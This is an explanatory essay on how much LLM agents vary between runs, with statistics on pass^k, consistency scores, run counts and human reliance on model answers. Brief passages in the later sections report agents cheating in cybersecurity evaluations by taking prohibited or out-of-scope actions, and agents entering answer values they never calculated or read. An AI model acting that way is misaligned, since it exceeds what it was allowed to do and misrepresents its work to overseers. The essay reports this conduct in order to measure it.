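In one pair of runs at zero temperature, an agent had to change part of Django, a widely used web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched one specific file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The researchers attribute the opposite outcomes to that early difference, although one pair can't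 show how often such a small change in wording decides the result.

Both runs in the Django example used the same search command but searched different locations. A log that listed only tool names would have shown no difference at that step. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the order in which agents call tools from the details they pass to them, and hypothesizes that agents are much more consistent in the order.

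Most early differences between tokens probably don't change the action immediately. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared actions instead of tokens, over ten runs of 100 tasks on each of four models. By the second step, the actions had differed between runs on 18.8% of tasks. The rate was 50.5% for a Llama model but 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

The same study found that tasks with longer runs tended to produce more distinct sequences of actions. The Llama model was less accurate on tasks where its runs separated early, at 71.7% against 85.8%. Hard tasks could cause both early separation and errors, so this doesn't establish that one causes the other. Across the four models, agreement at the second step predicted correctness little or no better than chance.

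### What one score can say about an agent

Developers often compare agents by running each one once on every task and reporting the percentage solved. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on every task, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. For example, the model Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with one of the agent programs.

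Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results more stable. The standard deviation of the scores stayed the same in two of the six pairings of model and program and rose in the other four. With one program, zero temperature also reduced DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The median standard deviation was about 1.5 points. If two identical agents each attempted the 500 tasks once, their scores would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time. If one agent really were 2 points better, it would still come out behind about 17% of the time. The number of complete passes that each agent needs for a reliable comparison is approximately

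$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting 2 points takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. A large difference, such as 10 points, can be clear from a single pass.

The overall score doesn't show most of the variation in individual tasks, because new successes offset new failures. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that about 110 of the 500 tasks succeed in one of any two passes and fail in the other. A company choosing between agents might care mainly about the overall score, but this variation matters to a customer who has only one task.

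### Tasks that succeed only sometimes

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. An agent using GPT-5 attempted each of the 361 tasks in OSWorld ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%, so it solved about 42% of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

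The researchers then tested three possible causes: chance during execution, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs. This measure is pass^3, where pass^k is the probability that $k$ runs of a task all succeed.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
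| Cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the three runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Specific feedback after a failure, with up to five retries | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Claude became significantly less reliable after cosmetic changes, including a different cursor size and dock position. These changes did not affect how any application worked.

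To test the effect of randomness inside the model, the researchers ran three smaller models at zero temperature with batch-invariant computation. The share of tasks with three successes rose for two models and fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three models still succeeded on some runs of the same task and failed on others. Sampling and batching could not have caused these differences, so they presumably came from the computer environment.

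Clarifying the instructions helped more consistently. One task asked for a "note" on a slide, which could mean a comment or a speaker note, but only a speaker note passed the test. However, the clarifications drew on the code that graded the tasks, so they included details that an ordinary user might not know to give. The feedback relied on similar information.

### After one successful run

Suppose a supervisor in the benefits office watches an agent process a claim correctly and then approves its plan for routine use. The successful run shows that the agent can do the task, but it is little evidence of how often the agent will succeed.

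Bjarnason and colleagues' results can be used to roughly estimate the chance that an agent that succeeds once on a randomly chosen task would also succeed in four more runs. DeepSWE-preview, with one of the agent programs, succeeded in 34.4% of runs on average, and the chance that five runs of a task would all succeed was 15.5%. Dividing 15.5 by 34.4 gives an estimate of 45%. The same calculation gives 77% for Devstral-2, a stronger model from Mistral. These are averages over programming tasks, and the figure for a benefits claim could be higher or lower.

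Holding the agent to the approved plan does not fully solve the problem. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave the three smaller models the same written plan in every run of a task, at zero temperature. After one success, the chance that the next two runs would also succeed was still only 64% to 72%, by the same kind of calculation. A plan leaves many details open, and the agent has to adapt each step to what is on the screen.

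Those plans came from the task description and a first screenshot, whereas the supervisor's plan has already worked once. The researchers also tested plans based on several earlier runs, with correct information about which had succeeded. After two rounds of refinement, the chance of two further successes rose from about 85% to 90% for GPT-5 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi, but fell from 92% to 91% for Claude. A supervisor who has watched one run has less information to plan with than the researchers did, because there is no failed run to compare it with.

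## Measuring how much a system varies between runs

Because "one run is one draw," as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts it, measuring how often a model or agent gives the same result means running it repeatedly on the same request and summarising the outcomes. There are several ways to do this, and the choice of method can make the same system look dependable or erratic.

### Agreement between runs

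The simplest measure is the share of runs that give the most common answer. For the caseworker's claim, that answer is "eligible", and the share is 70%.

A closely related measure is the chance that two runs disagree. If one answer has probability $p$ and the other $1-p$, two runs can disagree in either order, so the two products add up:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$$

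If two claimants had identical circumstances and the office ran the model once for each, they would get different answers 42% of the time. That is close to the 50% that coin tosses would give, even though the model gives its more common answer in 70% of runs. With more than two possible answers, the chance of disagreement is one minus the sum of their squared probabilities. If those probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance is 62%.

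Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a score from 0 to 1 that they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times. If a share $s$ of the runs succeeds, the task gets the score below, and the agent's overall score is the average across all tasks:

$$\text{task score} = (2s-1)^2$$

The score is one minus twice the chance that two runs disagree. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. If "eligible" is the correct answer, the caseworker's claim scores $(2 \times 0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.16$. The score falls quickly as the runs begin to split. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts, which would score 0.04.

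The formula records only whether each run succeeded. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question scores a perfect 1, because it failed every time. An office that cares about treating claimants equally should therefore also measure how much the answers differ.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two common measures for agents, pass@k and pass^k, differ by one character but answer almost opposite questions. While pass^k requires all $k$ runs to succeed, pass@k requires only one. For a single task with success probability $p$ and independent runs:

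$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If "eligible" is the correct answer for the caseworker's claim, the chance that at least one of three runs is correct (pass@3) is 97%, and the chance that all three are correct (pass^3) is 34%. As the number of runs (k) increases, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches zero, although the model has not changed.

A high pass@k is useful when someone can easily recognise a correct result. A programmer can generate three versions of a program, test them automatically and keep one that works. The caseworker has no such test and sees only one answer. Pass^k is more relevant for work in which every run takes effect. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses it because an agent that passes a test once might fail three times out of five.

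For a set of tasks, pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the overall pass rate to the power k gives the wrong result because it treats every task as equally difficult. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The model passed in 19.3% of runs. Raising 19.3% to the fifth power implies that it would pass all five runs on 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 12 tasks, or 13.8%.

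Another 12 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others, averaging about two passes in five. If the benchmark had run each task only once, it could have counted any of these 24 tasks as a success, even though half of them did not pass every time.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the office tests an agent ten times on one claim and it succeeds eight times. The office wants to know the chance that eight further runs would all succeed. The simplest estimate takes the observed success rate and raises it to the eighth power, which gives $0.8^8$, or 17%. The standard combinatorial estimate instead asks what share of the possible groups of eight runs, chosen from the ten, contain only successes:

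$$\frac{\binom{8}{8}}{\binom{10}{8}} = \frac{1}{45} = 2.2\%$$

The combinatorial estimate is right on average. If the true success rate were 80% and the office repeated the ten-run test many times, the estimates would average 17%. But any one test can give only four values: 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight, and zero after seven or fewer. The power estimate changes more smoothly but is too high on average. It would average about 29% in the same tests, because a lucky test raises the eighth power much more than an unlucky one lowers it.

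Ten runs are too few to estimate the chance that a system succeeds eight times in a row. If it succeeds in eight of ten runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate goes from 49% to 94%. If runs are independent, the chance of eight straight successes is that rate raised to the eighth power, so its interval goes from 0.3% to 63%.

Outcome consistency is also too high on average when the number of runs is small. With five runs, a system that succeeds half the time cannot produce an even split. A result of three against two scores 0.04, four against one scores 0.36, and five against none scores 1. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 0.2, although the true score is 0. In general, if the true score is $C$ and each task has $K$ runs, the expected result is

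$$E[\hat{C}] = C + \frac{1-C}{K}$$

The caseworker's claim has a true score of 0.16, but its expected score after five runs is 0.33. The formula $(K\hat{C}-1)/(K-1)$ removes this bias and corrects the coin-flip system's score from 0.2 to 0.

A short test can also miss the variation entirely. Five runs of the caseworker's claim would all give the same answer 17% of the time. If the model gave its most common answer in 90% of runs, that figure would rise to 59%.

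The number of runs needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a probability $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Ten runs estimate the caseworker's 70% with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes 81 runs, and reducing it to 5 points takes 323. Far fewer runs can identify the most common answer. "Eligible" would be the majority answer in 84% of five-run tests and 92% of eleven-run tests.

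For comparisons between agents, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs in advance and reporting pass@k and pass^k as optimistic and pessimistic bounds. Setting the number beforehand also makes it harder to stop at a convenient result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for a complete pass through their benchmark. With that much variation, the best of five passes would exceed the agent's true average by about 1.7 points, which is almost as large as many of the improvements developers report.

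### Separating difficult tasks from unstable ones

Two models can have the same average success rate for different reasons. Suppose an office tests both on ten claims. Model A always gets the same seven right and the same three wrong, while Model B has a 70% chance of getting each claim right. If the office runs each claim once, both models will get about seven right, and the office cannot tell them apart.

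Repeated runs can. If a correct result counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the scores is 0.21 for both models. Statisticians split this total into differences between tasks and noise between runs of the same task:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}} \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

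All of Model A's variance is between tasks, so $\rho$ is 1, while all of Model B's is within tasks, so $\rho$ is 0. Model A is much easier to work with, because staff can learn which claims it gets wrong and handle those themselves. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar example to argue that consistency needs its own measure, even if models will become consistent as they become more capable. They accept that a model that is always right is always consistent, but say that current agents are far from that point.

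The split has to account for the limited number of runs. Even if all tasks were identical, their average scores over $K$ runs would differ by chance, with a variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/K$. For example, if every task were a coin flip run five times, the averages would have a variance of 0.05, which an analyst would mistake for a difference in difficulty without a correction.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sediqin and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so $\rho$ was 0.78. Roughly a fifth of the variation in the recorded scores therefore came from which run the benchmark happened to save. Most tasks contributed very little of it. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 across its five runs, compared with 0.350 for the tasks whose result changed, so an average noise level would not describe either the stable tasks or the changing ones well.

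These variances also help a tester decide whether to spread a limited number of runs over more tasks or repeat the same ones. With 435 runs, five on each of 87 tasks would give a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points for the average score on tasks of this kind, while one on each of 435 tasks would give about 2.1 points. Adding tasks is better for estimating the average, but only repeats show which tasks have results that vary between runs.

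Three runs may not be enough to tell whether a model fails at a task every time or only sometimes. In an expense-claim task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. *SaaS-Bench* suggests that this failure is deterministic, but a model with a one-in-three chance of doing well on each run would do badly three times in a row about 30% of the time.

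Even with five runs each time, a task's results can vary on one occasion and agree on another. Sediqin and colleagues sorted results into pass, partial and fail, and called a task varied if its five runs did not all fall in the same category. In their first tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25.3% of the 87 tasks varied. When they repeated 50 of those tasks with the same configuration, they expected about 13 to vary, but 23 (46.0%) did. This difference looks too large for chance alone. The 50 tasks were a stratified sample, so they may have included more unstable tasks than a simple random sample would, or the service may have changed between the two sets of tests.

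### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, and ran every task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine information. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes records in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the other 26.

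Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the ability to predict failure. A consistency score estimated from five runs is too high on average, so the true consistency was probably lower than published.

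The group also compared the actions that agents took. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares their order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an agent looks up a purchase, checks the refund policy and issues the refund. In a second run, it checks the policy first, then looks up the purchase and issues the refund. Each action occurs once in both runs, so they score 1 for frequency. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three positions, so they score only 0.33 for order.

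In both benchmarks, agents were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to weak planning, but some of the variation may be more harmless. In the refund example, the customer gets the same refund in either order. The changing order would still inconvenience an auditor who has to compare runs. The researchers accept that variety can be useful when an agent meets an unexpected obstacle.

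The study also scored how consistent costs were, using $e^{-\text{CV}}$, where CV is the standard deviation divided by the average. If successful runs of a task cost 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the score is 0.61. Costs varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because GAIA lets agents search the open web and take as many steps as they choose.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. But the formula also favours weak models. An agent that succeeds in 10% of all runs cannot score below 0.64, however its successes are distributed, whereas one that succeeds in half of them can score 0. The score is therefore not entirely independent of accuracy, although the researchers intended it to be. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on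 harder questions, and the researchers think this is because the models failed every time.

The study is less informative about what causes the variation. The researchers set the temperature to zero so that any remaining differences would come from sources other than sampling, such as how the server batches requests. But six of the 15 models were reasoning models, which do not let users set the temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Sampling may account for part of those models' variation. On GAIA, web pages could also have changed between runs. These uncertainties hardly matter to a customer, because the same models on the same services would vary for the same mixture of reasons.

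Newer models still vary between runs. Sediqin and colleagues examined five runs of each of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. They compared five configurations, which included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the model, between 27.3% and 42.4% of tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Counting only the first run of each task would have given 180 passes across the five configurations, but in 68 of those cases the same configuration failed the task in at least one later run. The runs came from a public leaderboard, so the agent programs and settings could differ.

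Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam. A developer's claim that a new version is more consistent may therefore hold for some kinds of work but not others.

### Behaviour that appears in few runs

Some behaviour is serious enough to matter even if it is rare. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looks for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. It defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

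If a behaviour has probability $r$ in each run, the chance that it never appears in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$. A behaviour that occurs in 6.3% of runs, half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, would be absent from ten test runs about half the time.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6% | 26% | 23 |
| 7.8% | 44% | 37 |
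| 6.3% | 52% | 47 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

With 95% confidence, ten runs without a problem rule out only the possibility that the problem occurs in more than about 26% of runs. This calculation assumes that the behaviour is equally likely in every run. If an agent cheats only when a task blocks the normal route, repeating an easy task will never reveal it, so the tester needs a wider range of tasks.

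Comparing two rare rates takes even more runs. If one model misbehaved in 1 of every 1,000 runs and another in 1 of every 2,000, a tester would need about 47,000 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks for its coding agent, Codex. It reported roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour with Astra. Few organisations that buy these systems could repeat such a test.

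Agarwal and colleagues use fewer resources to find fragile points in an agent's task. They save the state of a simulated task at each required stage and run the agent from there several times, eight by default. At the weakest stage in their demonstration, the agent succeeded in 37.5% of continuations without deliberate interference. If that is three successes out of eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 69%. The method can therefore help researchers decide where to look, but measuring the risk would take more continuations.

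### When consistent answers are wrong

A caseworker can find errors by asking a model the same question several times and distrusting it when its answers differ, but only if wrong answers vary more than correct ones.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question in a multiple-choice general knowledge test ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same answer at least nine times. The table shows the results for three of the models at low and high temperatures. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

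| Model | Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Not consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 21% |
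| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 50% |

At the low temperature, the larger Llama model answered 98% of the questions consistently, but its answers to 18% of all questions were consistently wrong. Checking for disagreement between runs would have caught only about one in twenty of its errors.

At a higher temperature, disagreement between runs exposed more of the wrong answers. For the Qwen model, the share of consistently wrong answers fell from 15% to 10%, while average accuracy hardly changed. False alarms also increased, because some correct answers became inconsistent. An office that lowers the temperature to get steadier answers may therefore remove one of the few visible signs that an answer is doubtful.

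These models are now old and had to give the letter of their answer without reasoning first, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current systems. But newer models can have the same problem. If a model has learned an outdated benefits rule, it can apply the rule the same way every time.

Tests of newer agents on Agents' Last Exam provide similar evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest share of tasks whose result varied between runs, at 18%. It also had the highest share of runs in which Sediqin and colleagues judged that the agent had reached an answer without doing the work, for example by entering a value it had neither calculated nor read anywhere. They judged this to have happened in 50.5% of its runs, compared with 10.3% for Claude Opus 5.

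### Grouping answers by meaning

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but ordinary replies can differ in wording and still agree. Semantic entropy measures how much replies disagree, ignoring differences in wording. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) credit the approach to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024), who studied models answering single questions.

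To apply it to the benefits claim, an analyst samples ten replies. Software, often another language model, then puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other. "She qualifies" and "the claimant is eligible" go together, while "she does not meet the conditions" goes in another group. Suppose seven replies mean "eligible" and three mean "not eligible". The analyst calculates each group's share $p_i$ and combines the shares using the formula for entropy:

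$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = -(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3) \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

If all ten replies had the same meaning, the result would be zero. With two meanings, it would be highest when they were equally common, at 1 bit. If the analyst had not grouped the replies by meaning and every reply was worded differently, the result would have been 3.3 bits whether or not the replies agreed.

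How answers should be grouped depends on what they are used for. "Eligible at the full rate" and "eligible at the reduced rate" give the same eligibility decision but different payments, so grouping them together would hide a difference that matters to the claimant.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every run. If all ten replies apply an outdated rule and conclude "eligible", the entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were correct. A low value can therefore show that the answer varies little between runs, but not that it is right.

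A high value is also hard to interpret. One model might apply the rules correctly but interpret the caseworker's phrase "lives with partner" as meaning a spouse in 70% of runs and a flatmate in 30%. Another might interpret the phrase correctly but lack the rule and answer "eligible" in 70% of runs. Both have a semantic entropy of 0.88 bits, but the first needs a clearer question and the second needs the text of the rules.

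In the earlier experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues, ambiguous questions tended to produce separate peaks in the distribution of answers, while missing knowledge tended to produce a flatter spread, so the shape of the distribution can help tell the two apart. Telling them apart requires looking at the whole distribution, since entropy reduces it to one number. It also requires separate runs, because when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 25 guesses in a single reply, the guesses did not distinguish the types of uncertainty well.

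With only two possible answers, the distribution of answers can't show why runs disagree, so the caseworker would have to reword the question to find out. If replacing "partner" with "spouse" makes the answers agree, the word "partner" was probably causing the disagreement. If the answers still split 70 to 30, the model may not have learned the rule.

### Warning signs from agents

Semantic entropy is harder to apply to an agent, because someone has to decide which actions count as the same. One refund of £50 and two refunds of £25 give the customer the same amount, but an accountant may treat them differently. Two runs may also differ because a search returned different results, and that difference does not measure the model's own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues point out that examining the model alone cannot reveal uncertainty that comes from its tools or surroundings.

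Other signals need only one run. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) measured how entropy changed within a single run after each tool call, using two agents with about 8 billion parameters. Entropy fell after calls that another language model rated as good and often rose after those it rated as poor. This could help a developer notice an unhelpful search, but it does not show whether another run would have chosen a different action.

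Asking the agent how confident it is has worked less well. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining the results from all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks.

In the Princeton study, agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. On τ-bench, most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to do so. On GAIA, most models' ratings were somewhat informative, so a company could not assume that confidence ratings tested on one kind of task would work on another.

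## What happens to a decision that rests on one answer out of many

A caseworker can overrule the model, so its randomness affects claimants only as far as the caseworker relies on it. Suppose the caseworker follows the model 80% of the time and otherwise ignores it and finds the claim eligible. A refusal then requires the model to answer "not eligible" (30%) and the caseworker to follow it (80%), which happens for 24% of such claims. The chance that two identical claims end differently is

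$$2 \times 0.24 \times 0.76 \approx 36\%$$

Two runs of the model disagree 42% of the time, so the caseworker's independence removes only about 6 percentage points of the difference. The table shows results for other levels of reliance, including for a caseworker who refuses the claim whenever they don't follow the model.

| Reliance on the model | Claims end differently if the caseworker otherwise approves | Claims end differently if the caseworker otherwise refuses |
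|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 42% |
| 80% | 36% | 49% |
| 50% | 26% | 46% |
| 20% | 11% | 24% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A caseworker who relies on the model in 80% or 50% of cases and refuses the rest makes outcomes less predictable than the model alone would. The model approves 70% of the time, and the extra refusals bring the approval rate closer to 50%.

These figures depend on the assumptions that each claim gets its own run, that the caseworker's unaided judgment never changes, and that the caseworker follows favourable and unfavourable answers equally often. They also depend on what "80%" means. A caseworker who would approve the claim anyway approves it after every "eligible", so only the response to "not eligible" affects the outcome. If 80% is instead how often the decision matches the model's answer, 70 of those 80 percentage points come from "eligible" answers that the caseworker would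 have matched anyway. The caseworker then follows only a third of the "not eligible" answers, and identical claims end differently 18% of the time, half the original figure.

Real reliance can be far lower than 80%. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. Two conventional predictive models of similar accuracy gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the researchers chose at random which model's score to show. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, compared with an effect of 80 points in the caseworker example. The 0.42-point increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

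The result is less reassuring in relative terms, because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so a lucky score could still have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues had trained the models to predict admissions, so admission rates would have risen with the displayed score even if the officers had ignored it. They nonetheless cite that rise as their reason for treating the scores as meaningful inputs. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, which gave them more to weigh against the model than a caseworker has with a thin file and a one-word answer.

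### Running the model again

A caseworker who doubts a model's answer can ask again, and the effect depends on how they decide when to stop. They might fix the number of runs in advance and take the majority answer, or stop as soon as the model gives an answer they like.

| Runs allowed | Majority answer is "eligible" | Someone who wants a refusal gets one | Someone who wants an approval gets one |
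|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 66% | 97% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 92% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Voting moves the result towards the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. A majority of five runs is correct 84% of the time if the claimant qualifies, compared with 70% for one run, but only 16% of the time if the claimant does not qualify, compared with 30% for one run. Voting still makes treatment more equal. Two identical claims get different majority answers 27% of the time with five runs each, and 14% with eleven.

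When users rerun a model until it gives the answer they want, their preference determines the decision. With up to five runs each, a caseworker who wants to refuse the claim has an 83% chance of getting an answer that supports refusal, and a colleague who wants to approve it will almost always get one that supports approval. Each can then truthfully cite the model in support of their decision.

An answer picked from several runs is also weaker evidence about the claim than an answer from a single run. If the model rejects this claim in 30% of runs and a weaker one in 70%, a single run is 2.3 times as likely to return "not eligible" for the weaker claim. If the caseworker can run the model five times, the chance of at least one rejection is 99.8% for the weaker claim and 83% for this one, so a rejection is only 1.2 times as likely for the weaker claim. A supervisor who sees one rejection and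 doesn't know how many runs came before it will take it as stronger evidence than it is.

The caseworker may be misled as well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to infer a hidden rule from examples supplied by a chatbot. All the examples fitted the true rule, but an ordinary chatbot tended to choose ones that also fitted the participant's guess. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, though the change varied widely between people. Someone who reruns a model until it agrees with them selects answers in a similar way. This is only an analogy, because that person knows about the discarded answers and may allow for them.

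### Why agreement between runs is weak confirmation

The voting figures assume that runs are independent, meaning that one random draw does not affect the next. The runs' errors can still be correlated, because every run uses the same trained model and the same account of the claim.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and three runs give the same answer. If the runs' errors were independent, the odds that the answer is right would be $4^3$ to 1, a probability of over 98%. If the model just repeats itself, the probability is still 80%. Agreement also added little evidence for the larger Llama model in the multiple-choice test by Pinhanez and colleagues. At the low temperature, the model was right on about 80% of all questions and about 82% of those where at least nine of its ten answers agreed.

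Part of a model's error is common to all its runs, and part comes from the individual draw. For a numerical estimate, such as a claimant's weekly hours, the error variance of an average over $k$ runs is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{k}$$

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the part of the variance that the runs don't share. If the shared part makes up 80% of the variance, averaging ten runs reduces the total by 18%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than 20%.

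People who overlook shared sources treat related pieces of evidence as if they were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects a person who combines an AI system's estimate with their own.

In their model, the person and the AI estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of equally informative clues. Each sees some of the clues and averages them. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate both estimates are and weights them accordingly, but wrongly treats them as independent, and so counts the shared clues twice. The expected squared error is then

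$$\frac{1}{S}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{S}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of three precisions (one divided by the variance): $\tau_0$ for the person's prior knowledge, $\tau_H$ for the person's clues and $\tau_A$ for the AI's clues. If the estimates were independent, the error would be $1/S$. Overlap increases this error by the fraction inside the brackets.

For example, suppose a caseworker has read ten documents and the AI has read five, four of which the caseworker has also read, so the overlap is 0.8. The caseworker's prior knowledge is worth another ten documents, and ten documents have a precision of 1. The caseworker's expected squared error is 0.500 without the AI and 0.493 if the caseworker uses its estimate optimally, but it rises to 0.528 if the caseworker double counts by treating all five of the AI's documents as new. A caseworker who double counts would therefore do better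 not to see the AI's estimate, even though the AI has read one useful document that the caseworker hasn't.

Amin and colleagues show that when less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, its estimate always helps, even with double counting. When more than half overlaps, it helps only if

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$$

In the example, the AI would have to read more than twelve documents with the same overlap, and by then it would be more accurate alone than the caseworker is with its help. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap would never do worse by seeing the estimate.

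This result is theoretical and rests on simple assumptions, including normally distributed clues and a person who makes only one kind of mistake. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research. Their model also doesn't include repeated runs, but double counting should be an even greater risk there, because two runs of one AI model on the same file share nearly all their information.

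### Asking a different model

A second model might seem to offer more independent confirmation because its training is different. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ten people aged 23 to 29 who regularly used at least two models. The participants kept diaries for four days and were then interviewed. All ten had a main model and used others as needed, often because they thought another model was better at a particular job. Four also used a second model to check information that had to be reliable.

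Participants who checked one model's answer with another could undermine the independence they wanted. One pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT and asked ChatGPT to assess it. Another took ChatGPT's answer to Gemini for supporting evidence, then asked ChatGPT whether the evidence was correct. In both cases, the second model's input contained the first model's conclusion, and the second participant also asked for support rather than an independent answer. Asking both models the original question separately would be a better test.

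Three participants sometimes preferred to improve their request and try the same model again. One of them, a computer science student, kept adding test cases until the output passed. The student was also rerunning the model until a welcome answer appeared, but used an external test to judge the answers. Pyo and colleagues did not measure whether any of these methods made participants' answers more accurate.

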